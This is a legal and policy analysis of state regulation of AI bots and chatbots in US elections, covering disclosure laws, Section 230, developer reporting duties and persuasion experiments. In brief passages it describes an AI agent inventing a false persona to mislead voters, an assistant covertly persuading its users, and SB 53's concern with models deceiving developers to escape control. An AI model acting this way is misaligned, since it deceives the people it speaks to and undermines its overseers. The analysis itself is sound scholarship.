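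California therefore has the stronger argument in a facial challenge to its election clause, at least under exacting scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the case would be close. It is hard to think of a less restrictive measure than requiring a notice only from people who use bots to deceive, but the state would need evidence that the notice helps voters. New Jersey's law is more vulnerable because it burdens people who don't intend to mislead anyone.

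Someone prosecuted over an anonymous account would have a strong as-applied defence. The state could reduce the risk of losing on that defence by requiring prosecutors to meet the test for defamation plaintiffs in Dendrite v. Doe, a New Jersey decision, before learning who runs an account. Under that test, a plaintiff who wants a court to unmask an anonymous speaker must notify the speaker, identify the offending statements, produce evidence for each element of the claim, and persuade the judge that the need for the speaker's identity outweighs the harm of exposure. Prosecutors would not need to meet these conditions against a campaign or vendor that openly runs its own chatbot.

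As another repair, the law review comment *I Smell a Bot* proposes widening the statute's commercial provision so that the legislature no longer appears to target politics. That would help against the charge of content discrimination, but the wider provision would still not cover a campaign's ordinary posts, because asking for a vote is not commerce.

### Three cases

Suppose Rivera's campaign puts a chatbot called Maya on its website. Maya speaks in the first person, argues for Rivera and never denies being an AI, because no visitor asks. The campaign would almost certainly avoid liability in California. Silence alone is poor evidence of an intent to mislead, so a prosecutor would look for instructions telling Maya to dodge the question, or for simulated typing pauses and a stock photograph of a woman. The prosecutor would also have to show deception about content, and Maya's account of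 Rivera's record may be accurate. Finally, the prosecutor would have to show that a chatbot on a web page is an "account". AB 410 would have added the words "or application", which suggests that its drafters saw this gap.

New Jersey's law would probably apply from Maya's first message. Utah's rule, if it covered campaigns, would require disclosure only if a visitor asked. The intent element protects a campaign that never thought about a notice and equally protects one that considered a notice and decided not to give one.

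In the second case, an AI agent runs an account, and a volunteer checks it each Sunday and deletes the occasional post. Whether this is a bot in California depends on what "the result of a person" means. On a loose reading, every post results from her instruction to promote Rivera, but on a stricter one almost none does, since she wrote nothing. The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019) covers the agent much more clearly, because it refers to posts "not directly generated by a live natural person". AB 410's sponsor moved in the other direction and agreed to exempt bots with some human oversight, by analogy with a California law on AI-written messages to patients. But that law requires a licensed professional to have read the message, which is far more than a Sunday glance at the feed. A drafter who wants to exempt supervised accounts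 should require someone to read each post before it goes out.

Intent is an even harder question. If the volunteer told the agent to pose as a Fresno nurse, she meant to mislead. If she told it only to win votes and the agent invented the nurse, no person intended the deception, as California's law requires. An operator can therefore evade the statute by giving a capable agent a goal and not asking how it pursues it. The state's best answer is that the volunteer adopted the deception when she read the posts and left the agent running, but that argument gives operators a reason not to read the posts.

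In the third case, a volunteer has a chatbot write her posts, then publishes them under her own name. She owes no notice in California, because her account is not automated and she has misled nobody about who is speaking. New Jersey's definition might seem to cover her, since she did not "directly generate" the words, but it applies only to an "automated" account, and she publishes the posts herself. A court should read it that way, because forcing her to label her own opinions would come close to the Ohio rule struck down in McIntyre. In its analysis of a separate bill, on fake participation in government, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likewise proposed to protect people's freedom to use AI for their own engagement. Her position weakens if she loads a month of unread AI posts into scheduling software, because the account then runs itself under a real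 person's name. New Jersey could reasonably require a notice in that case, but California would still have to show that she meant to deceive someone.

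## Placing duties on platforms and AI developers

A bot-disclosure statute puts the duty to disclose on whoever runs the account, who may be anonymous, abroad, or a volunteer with no money. Platforms and AI developers are much easier to identify and fine, and they hold records that nobody else has. But a federal statute shields platforms from many state duties, and developers can object that a state is demanding their political opinions rather than facts about their products.

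### What Section 230 protects

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It also overrides inconsistent state law. In the Ninth Circuit, a company that invokes it must show three things:

- It provides an interactive computer service, a term that covers almost any website or app with many users.
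- The claim would treat it as a publisher or speaker.
- The information came from someone else.

Most disputes concern the middle element. Judges ask what the company would have to do to avoid liability. If it would have to review, edit or remove users' posts, Section 230 usually blocks the claim. The claim is much more likely to survive if the company could meet its duty without doing any of these things.

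### How California's AB 2655 failed

California's AB 2655 applied to websites, search engines, advertising networks and social networks with at least a million users in the state. When a Californian reported a realistic fake of a candidate, an elected official or an elections official, the platform had 36 hours to reply and 72 hours to act. In the 120 days before an election, it had to remove fakes likely to harm a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in the result. Earlier in the six months before the election, it had to label them. It also had to find and remove copies of fakes it had taken down. A candidate or official who disagreed with the platform's decision could sue.

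Judge Mendez, who also struck down AB 2839, ruled against the law from the bench on August 5, 2025. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), a partisan document, quotes his reasoning at length. He held that removing a post is a publisher's function, and that labeling one is too, because a label changes how the post appears. The reporting system also failed because it existed only to trigger removals and labels. *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025) reported that the challengers had also argued that the law violated platforms' own right to moderate content. The judge did not rule on the First Amendment.

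His second reason for rejecting the reporting system was Section 230(c)(2)(B), which protects a service from liability for "any action taken" to give people the technical means to restrict objectionable material. He counted a reporting tool as such a means. This reason is harder to reconcile with the text, because California would have punished platforms for failing to build an adequate tool, not for building one. That weakness will help the state little unless it also wins on the publisher question.

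The Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) protects only X and Rumble, a video site. California then agreed with the other plaintiffs not to enforce the law against any service that Section 230 covers, which leaves almost no services it can enforce the law against. The state appealed, X responded in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit had apparently not ruled by early December.

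On appeal, California argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers because they must remove whatever meets the law's definition and so have no editorial choice. X replies that Section 230 forbids taking that choice away. California also argues that the law enforces only a general duty to obey statutes, but that reasoning would exempt every state statute from Section 230. X has the stronger case on both points. Before the vote, the state's Senate Judiciary Committee had warned that a Section 230 challenge was likely.

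Applying the definition would also have required judgement. In August 2024 Kamala Harris's campaign posted a five-second clip of JD Vance saying that "sometimes the shoe fits" when Democrats call Republicans anti-union. It cut off his next words, "but not me and not Donald Trump." Every word in the clip was real, but the edit changed what he meant. A platform would have had three days to decide whether that was a fake, on a service where users publish about 170 billion posts a year. At least 866 people counted as candidates in the 2026 cycle. Officials and candidates could sue if a platform left a fake up, but nobody could sue if it removed a genuine post, so a cautious platform would have removed genuine posts along with fakes.

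States can still hold platforms to their own promises. In Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies (2024), the Ninth Circuit let users sue an anonymous-messaging app that had promised to unmask bullies and allegedly never did, but blocked their claim that the app's design was dangerous. A state could similarly use its consumer-protection law against a platform that advertises a ban on candidate deepfakes but doesn't enforce it. This works only where the platform has made a clear promise, and it gives platforms a reason to promise less.

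Companies that sue first now have a procedural advantage. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on August 10, the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's denial of Section 230 immunity. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), written for EFF, criticises the ruling because services will have to defend long and costly cases before an appeals court considers whether they are immune. A company that seeks an injunction before the state enforces anything, as X did, can appeal as soon as the judge rules on it. Legislators should therefore expect a lawsuit within weeks of the governor's signature.

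### Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own answers

Section 230 protects a service only for information that someone else provided. It treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content as a provider of that content. When a chatbot answers a voter's question about Rivera, no outside person wrote the answer. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the statute, agrees that it does not protect such output, according to Reason.

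Companies have been slow to invoke Section 230 to defend what their chatbots say. Character.AI did not raise it in the Garcia case, and a lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025) took that as a sign that the company doubted the defence. In the Starbuck suit against Google, Judge Meghan Adams relied on ordinary defamation rules when she refused to dismiss the case in July 2026, and Claims Journal reports no ruling on Section 230. She also declined to dismiss Starbuck's claim that Google had deliberately built a bias against him into the model, for which his evidence was the chatbot's own statement. She thought it too early to rule out that a model can describe its own programming, and that reasoning may be relevant to anyone trying to prove that a developer tuned its model against a candidate.

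Courts have yet to settle the question, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), which collects the nearest rulings. A federal judge in California held in Ryan v. X Corp. (2024) that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses AI to moderate posts. In Forrest v. Meta (2024) and Bouck v. Meta (2026), judges of the same court let claims go forward because Meta's AI tools may have helped to create the unlawful ads. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that Bouck accepted the plaintiffs' allegations as true and does not bind other courts. Miller's *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026) notes that a suit over sexual images of minors that xAI's Grok allegedly made from photographs may give a clearer answer. Congress could also settle the matter, but a 2023 bill by Senator Josh Hawley to exclude generative AI from the immunity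 did not pass.

Applied to elections, these rulings suggest different results for three common products:

- A search tool that quotes a user's post about Rivera word for word is probably immune for the quotation.
- An advertising tool that rewrites a campaign's attack on Rivera may make the platform a co-author, which a jury might have to decide.
- A chatbot that answers in its own words is probably not immune.

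A developer that claims Section 230 immunity must argue that other people supplied its chatbot's words, which undermines any First Amendment claim that they are its own editorial product. Some companies could lose both protections. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block California's restrictions on personalised feeds for minors. He compared the feeds to a mirror of each user's interests and found that they contained no expression by the platforms. The platforms have appealed. Crowell & Moring wrote in a follow-up alert that a feed which only mirrors its users should at least keep Section 230 immunity, while a feature that generates new content may have neither defence. For now, a state has more freedom to regulate a developer's chatbot than a social network's posts.

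### Archives of political ads

A duty to keep and publish records of political ads does not require a platform to remove or change them, so Section 230 is a weaker obstacle to it. In HomeAway v. Santa Monica (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule against processing bookings for unregistered holiday rentals, because the rule concerned the website's own transactions and did not require it to monitor listings. A platform's sale of an ad is likewise its own transaction.

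These duties are harder to defend under the First Amendment. In 2018, after Russian operators had used social media to interfere in the 2016 election, Maryland passed a law requiring archives of online political ads. It covered websites with at least 100,000 monthly visitors, including newspapers' sites. Each site had to post the buyer's identity and the amount paid within 48 hours of selling an ad, and keep further records, such as the audience the ad reached, for state inspectors. The Washington Post, the Baltimore Sun and other publishers sued, and in Washington Post v. McManus (2019) the Fourth Circuit affirmed a preliminary injunction protecting them.

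Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson stressed that Maryland had put the burden on neutral carriers of political speech instead of the speakers. A campaign will usually accept a disclosure rule because it needs to reach voters. A website that earns little from political ads can stop selling them, and Google had already done so in Maryland. The court did not choose between strict and exacting scrutiny because the law failed both. The Russian operators had relied mostly on unpaid posts, which the law did not cover, and Maryland had no evidence that they had bought ads on news sites.

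The ruling applied only to the publishers that sued, and the court did not decide whether the law would be constitutional as applied to a large social network. A Washington State case raised a similar question. Washington has long required anyone who sells political advertising, in any medium, to keep records of the buyer, the cost and the payment, and to show them to members of the public who ask. Digital sellers must also describe the audience that an ad targeted and reached. The state settled a first suit against Facebook in 2018 and sued again in 2020. In October 2022 a trial judge found that Facebook, by then renamed Meta, had intentionally broken the law 822 times, and fined it $24.6 million. The Washington Court of Appeals applied exacting scrutiny and affirmed in December 2024. Meta could still turn to the state Supreme Court, so there may be a later decision on the fine.

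Washington's law differs from Maryland's in two ways that a drafter can copy. It covers billboards and newspapers as well as websites, so it does not single out online publishers, and it has sellers provide records on request instead of building a public page. But Wilkinson's objection about neutral carriers applies to Washington too. Meta announced in 2018 that it would stop selling political ads in the state, although ads continued to appear. An archive rule for AI ads should therefore apply only to large sellers and require only information they already have. A platform that sells its own tools for generating ads knows when a campaign used them, but it usually cannot tell whether a campaign made a finished video with another company's model.

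### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

No American archive would capture a private conversation between a voter and a chatbot. Only the developer, or a campaign that deployed the chatbot, could describe what happened in it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's RAISE Act are the main existing templates for requiring developers to report on their systems. According to Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026), both put their heaviest duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold for the largest systems.

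Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, these companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must release a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York gives them 72 hours to report incidents. California also protects employees who report dangers.

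Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act covers political persuasion. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through specified causes such as weapons assistance, cyberattacks or a model escaping control, so a chatbot that moved two million votes would not qualify. Its reference to a model using deceptive techniques concerns deceiving the developer to evade its controls. The RAISE Act has a similar focus on mass harm. Developers may still test for persuasion. OpenAI's safety framework tracked persuasion as a risk until April 2025, when the company removed the category, and neither statute required the company to keep it.

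A legislator could add elections to the harms covered by SB 53, but that would be a poor choice. Companies would have to predict and rank election dangers in the framework the law requires, so the requirement would probably face strict scrutiny, as the climate-risk reports did in Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez. Requiring a company to describe only what it already does would be safer under X Corp. v. Bonta. The state would also have a weaker justification than it has for weapons, because nobody disputes the danger of weapons, while a chatbot's effect on votes is disputed.

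### Facts and judgements in duties on developers

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements and to tie each disclosure to how the company develops its product or how people use it. Each duty can therefore be written in two quite different ways.

| Duty | Version that asks for facts | Version that asks for judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Run a stated experiment and record how far participants' views moved | Certify that the model is not manipulative |
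| Reporting results | Give the measured change and the method | Explain how the model could distort an election |
| Incident reports | List accounts closed for breaking the company's own rules on political use | Report every "influence operation" |
| Researcher access | Let researchers query the public model on ordinary terms | Admit only researchers who study "disinformation" |
| Record keeping | Keep instructions and tuning targets that mention parties or candidates | Write a justification for each political answer |

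Suppose a state required a developer to recruit 2,000 adults, have half of them discuss a ballot measure with its model and the other half discuss cooking, and then compare the two groups' views on the measure. The result would be a number about the company's own product, much like the emissions figures in the disclosure requirement that survived in Sanchez. Campaigns choosing a vendor would want that number, and voters choosing an assistant might too.

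The developer has two good replies. First, the figure depends on the measure, the participants and the prompt, so a state that dictates all three also shapes the result. Second, a large shift in opinion does not show manipulation, because a model that explains a tax measure accurately may change more minds than one that makes false claims about it. A state can address the second reply by having the company record how many of the model's factual claims were false. The company would then publish both numbers without the word "manipulation" and let readers judge for themselves.

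A law requiring developers to test how persuasive a model is would be easier to defend than one requiring the model to score below a set limit before release. If a regulator could block a model because it persuades too well, the state would be licensing speech in advance, which courts have long regarded as the most suspect form of control. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a film censorship board to delay a film only briefly and required the board to go to court and prove its case. A regulator could not meet that standard with a persuasion score, because effective advocacy is lawful.

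Confidential reporting to a regulator protects trade secrets but is still subject to the First Amendment. After *Americans for Prosperity Foundation*, a state must show that officials will use the information they collect.

Incident reports work best when the company's own action triggers them. A developer that closes an account for running automated personas in a Senate race has already decided that the account broke its rules, so the report can give the date, the number of accounts and the race. A developer with no rule on political use would have nothing to report, so the state would learn least about the most permissive companies. A neutral numerical trigger, such as one customer sending more than a set number of automated messages that name a candidate, would partly fill that gap. To avoid the problem in Lamont, the report should leave out the names of voters who talked to the chatbot.

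Protecting researchers requires less legal intervention than the other duties. Persuasion experiments usually need only the public version of a model, and the main obstacle is contract terms that let the company ban accounts for testing it. A statute could forbid companies from punishing good-faith testing without compelling them to say anything. Requiring companies to hand over users' conversations would be harder, because it raises privacy problems for voters and exposes company secrets.

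Record keeping is the lightest duty, and it would be most useful against a developer that has taken a side. The instructions given to a model, the guidelines for the people who rate its answers, and the dates of changes to either would show whether someone chose to favor Rivera. In Herbert v. Lando (1979), the Supreme Court let a defamation plaintiff question journalists about their editorial decisions because he needed the evidence to prove his case. It added that a law opening the editorial process to inspection merely to satisfy curiosity, or to serve a general end such as the public interest, would be unconstitutional. A state should therefore require the company to keep the files but let officials demand them only when investigating a specific violation. Under City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the company must also have a chance to contest the demand before a neutral official without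 first facing a penalty.

California's AB 316, effective in January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, and Utah has a similar rule, Alston & Bird reports. Neither law creates a duty about elections, but a campaign sued for defamation in California could not defend itself by blaming its bot for falsely accusing an opponent of a crime. The plaintiff would still have to prove that some person acted with actual malice.

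Courts may accept stronger duties where the harm is clearer. When xAI asked a federal judge to block Minnesota's ban on technology that produces fake nude images, he weighed the hardships and refused "without hesitation," according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. A state should not expect to defend regulation of a model's political arguments as easily, since voters have a right to hear arguments.

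### The federal push against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that seeks a single, light national standard for AI. It directs the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that may compel developers or deployers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. This wording clearly invites scrutiny of laws requiring training-data and safety reports, and it could cover every developer duty described above. But an executive order cannot decide what the First Amendment forbids or cancel a state law. Canceling a state law requires a federal statute, a valid regulation under one, or a court ruling.

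By late June 2026 the agencies had achieved little, according to WLF, a free-market legal foundation. Commerce had not published its list of state laws. The Federal Communications Commission had not begun considering a national disclosure standard because it was to do so after that list appeared. The Federal Trade Commission was more than two months late with a statement on how far its powers over deception override state law. The order also threatens to withhold broadband money from states with laws on the Commerce list, but the list did not yet exist, so no state had lost money that way.

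The Justice Department did meet its deadline, setting up an AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026 to sue over state laws that it thinks burden interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. The commerce argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court refused in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross to strike down a California law merely because it affected farmers elsewhere. That decision supports state rules on chatbots that speak to the state's own voters.

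The Justice Department's first success came in a suit that xAI filed against Colorado on April 9, 2026 over the state's 2024 AI Act, which regulated AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The department joined the suit two weeks later, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court blocked the law within the next three days. On May 14 the governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The suit produced no appellate ruling on whether a state may compel AI disclosures, but it shows how quickly a state may retreat when the federal government joins a well-funded plaintiff.

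Congress could limit state AI laws far more than the task force could. In mid-2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would block state rules aimed at the development of AI models for three years but spare state laws on the deployment and use of AI. If Congress passed this draft, a state could probably still require a campaign's bot to identify itself, but a duty to test a model's persuasive power before release would be at serious risk of being blocked. Drafters can prepare by attaching the testing duty to the sale of a chatbot for political use instead of the training of the model.

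### Terms that government can set as a buyer

A government that buys an AI system can specify what it is buying. A secretary of state who orders a chatbot to answer questions about polling places may require it to refuse to recommend candidates, identify itself as an AI, keep logs and pass an accuracy test. The chatbot delivers the state's own message, so nobody's right to speak is at stake. Alston & Bird notes that the December 2025 order also lists state procurement, child safety and data-centre construction among the areas it would leave alone. The list does not include election laws.

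This power does not extend to speech outside the contract. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013), an earlier case in the dispute over foreign affiliates, the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that government may define the programme it pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr (1996) similarly protects contractors from losing government work because of their political speech.

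A state could therefore require the model it buys to give neutral answers to its residents, but it could not refuse to buy from a company because that company's public chatbot favours Rivera. A requirement that the vendor publish persuasion tests for every model it sells, including those the state never uses, falls between these two cases. A court would probably ask how the tests help the state judge the product it is buying.

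A state that finances campaigns could also offer matching funds on the condition that a candidate's chatbots disclose that they are AI. Buckley v. Valeo allowed Congress to make candidates accept spending limits in return for public money, because they could decline the money. The disclosure condition would bind only candidates who take the funds, not the outside groups that often run the harshest ads.

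## Building an evidence record

A state with a carefully written rule can still lose in court if it cannot prove that the rule addresses a real problem, as Minnesota found when it defended its law on campaign lies. Legislators now have much more evidence, because researchers have run large experiments on AI persuasion and on notices about it, but some of the results help challengers.

### How much proof each test demands

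The standard warning about inconclusive evidence is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Assn* (2011). California had barred shops from selling or renting violent video games to minors. It admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, but argued that the legislature could draw its own conclusion from competing psychological studies. The Court had allowed such predictions in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), but in that case it was reviewing a content-neutral rule under intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote, California bore the risk of uncertainty and "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

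Nearly all of California's research showed correlation, not causation, and the effects were small. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The state's main expert conceded that Bugs Bunny cartoons had the same effects, yet California had not restricted cartoons, which made the Court doubt its motives. Scalia added in a footnote that government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point by which its goals are advanced". By the same reasoning, a state that bans AI persuasion would have to show that AI causes substantial harm and explain why it does not also restrict television ads and human canvassers.

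Smith and Fallow (2011), in *High Court's Brown v. EMA Message*, noted that courts vary widely in how they treat governments' factual claims. Under exacting scrutiny, a state defending a "paid for by" line can rely on decades of experience, including the evidence in Citizens United v. FEC of groups that ran ads under misleading names, but a state defending an AI notice has no such history to draw on. In Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC (2000), a case about contribution limits, the Supreme Court said that the evidence a government needs depends on the "novelty and plausibility" of its justification, so a state should expect to prove more about AI than about donors.

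For limits on commercial speech, Edenfield v. Fane (1993) requires proof that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it "to a material degree". Florida lost that case because it had no studies to support its ban on accountants soliciting clients in person. Two years later, in Florida Bar v. Went For It, a two-year study with survey results helped the Florida Bar defend a rule that barred lawyers from writing to accident victims for 30 days after an accident. Zauderer review requires the least evidence. In Milavetz v. United States (2010), the Court upheld required statements in debt-relief ads without asking for a survey, because the risk of deception was obvious. Even under Zauderer, the harm must be more than hypothetical, and California failed to show that in NIFLA.

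### What the persuasion experiments found

Recent experiments avoid the main failing of the evidence in Brown. Researchers randomly assign people to talk with a persuasive AI or not, so they can attribute later differences between the groups to the conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model told to argue for it, and rated it again. On average the conversation moved opinion 9.4 points, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have moved it an estimated 15.9 points. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of one model,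 GPT-4o, remained. Giving models personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, so the study offers weak support for a law aimed at AI microtargeting.

Lin and colleagues tested in *Nature* whether AI could persuade people about candidates instead of issues. Before the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and they ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved up to ten points, and roughly one in ten respondents there changed how they said they would vote, The Star's *Studies* (2025) reported. Petrova's *AI can change political opinions* (2025) reported that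 about a third of the shift remained weeks later. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

A state must also answer the Bugs Bunny objection, and newer work helps. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models compete with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. The AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9, although the humans could win cash prizes and had time to prepare. Its lead over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made its replies as short and slow as the debaters' own. That result could support a content-neutral cap on the length or speed of a bot's replies, but the cap would work by giving voters less information, including accurate information.

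The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A state can rely on the 12.9-point figure if it is worried about conversations in the last week of a campaign, but if it regulates all year, it has to explain why that is justified when the effect shrinks to 1.9 points.

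*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the most difficult result for states. The study gave 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota a general-purpose assistant to use in daily life. For one group, the assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation naturally allowed it. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. In a hypothetical ballot on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by one point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

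The hidden campaign failed partly because users' conversations rarely gave the assistant a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. Conversations about elections are even rarer. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and that users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. A challenger could use these numbers against a ban on chatbots recommending candidates like Rivera.

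The numbers are weaker evidence against a rule for campaign texting bots, which raise the subject themselves and argue openly. Those bots are limited by how many people reply. Velez and colleagues also changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade more effectively.

Evidence from actual elections is much thinner. *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a search for election-related AI content found only 71 examples. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI ads in 2026, which shows that such ads are now common, but not that they changed votes.

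### Why accuracy matters more than persuasive power

A larger effect on opinion does not by itself give the state a stronger reason to regulate. In Sorrell v. IMS Health, the Supreme Court wrote that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". A state has no legitimate interest in stopping a chatbot from winning votes with accurate arguments, which voters have a right to hear. It does have an interest in protecting voters from false claims, but United States v. Alvarez limits how it may do so.

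In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker, which they compared with professional human fact-checkers, to rate 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them more accurate than not, but in the most persuasive setups 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since one model told to use fabricated information made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion much better, and models that made more claims also tended to make more mistakes.

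In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied. This finding helps a state that has to show why voters cannot simply discount bad information. A challenger can answer that some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, whom the state does not regulate.

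Any accuracy rule may also affect one political side more than the other. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia. That imbalance alone would not make a neutral rule viewpoint-based, but a legislature that cited the finding to justify its law would supply evidence of bias.

### What happens when people see a notice

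Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message supporting one of four little-known policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The message raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made no significant difference.

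The label did change readers' beliefs about who wrote the message. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. Of those who saw no label, 31% thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that a chatbot reduced people's confidence in unfounded beliefs equally well whether the researchers called it an AI or a human expert.

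Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested notices in a chatbot that 1,500 British adults understood to be speaking for a campaign. With no notice, the chatbot moved opinion 12.6 points. With a card before the chat and a banner throughout, both saying that AI was involved, the effect was 13.1 points. When the card also revealed the chatbot's goal and instructions, the effect fell to 6.3 points. In every group, including the one that saw no notice, 98% to 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI.

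General warnings can work too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that developers and others can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48%. Also telling participants which side the model would argue had no significant additional effect. These results make it harder for a state to justify forcing campaigns to print the warning, because a challenger would argue that the state could publish it itself as a less restrictive alternative. The state could reply that participants read the warning just before they talked to the AI, while a voter might see a public notice weeks earlier.

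Warnings can also weaken accurate arguments. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions under instructions not to fabricate evidence. It was less persuasive when the researchers had told people it was politically biased.

AI labels on campaign ads seem to hurt the candidates who use them. Researchers at New York University showed more than 1,000 people ads by fictional candidates, some with AI disclaimers. Participants found the candidates with disclaimers less trustworthy and less appealing, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. In attack ads, the label hurt the attacker more than the target. Participants from both parties still wanted a disclaimer whenever a campaign used AI,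 even for something harmless, according to Slashdot.

*AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, in Campaigns & Elections, reports that the political consultants' foundation found that a disclaimer made viewers more sceptical even of ads without AI content. Consultants have an interest in that result, but it matches the university's finding. It is most useful for challenging a law like Tennessee's, under which an advertiser could lose viewers' trust over a stock image that deceives nobody.

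### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose Rivera's campaign runs a texting bot a month before an election in which two million people will vote. Every number in this table is invented.

| Step | Assumed rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voters the bot texts | | 1,000,000 |
| Voters who hold a full conversation | 1% of those texted | 10,000 |
| Voters who switch to Rivera straight afterwards | 10% of those who talk | 1,000 |
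| Voters who still support Rivera on election day because of the bot | 40% of those who switched | 400 |
| Votes that "You are talking to an AI" removes | 0% of the 400 | 0 |
| Votes that a notice of the bot's goal and instructions removes | 50% of the 400 | 200 |
| Voters who learn from the AI notice that they are not texting a person | 60% of those who talk | 6,000 |

The rates for lasting effect and for the two notices are close to the experimental results. The switching rate is the weakest assumption, because most experiments measure movement on an opinion scale, and a voter who moves from 20 to 30 may still vote the same way. The zero effect assumed for the AI notice is also uncertain, because within Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's margin of error the notice could remove about 65 of the 400 votes or add about as many.

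The bot changes 400 votes, or 0.02% of the total, which would matter only in an extremely close race. The result depends mostly on how many people talk to the bot. If ten times as many did, it would change 4,000 votes without becoming any more persuasive. For now, traditional campaign methods scale better than chatbots, according to a study described in PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

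### Defending the notice as information

If the state says its AI notice protects the election from persuasion, a challenger can point to the estimate that the notice changes zero votes. If the state also required the bot to reveal its goal and instructions, it could cite an effect of 200 votes out of two million, but the challenger would quote Scalia on marginal percentage points. A notice that eliminated the bot's entire 400-vote effect would be worse for the state in one respect, because it would show that the law works by making lawful advocacy less effective, which Sorrell does not allow as a purpose.

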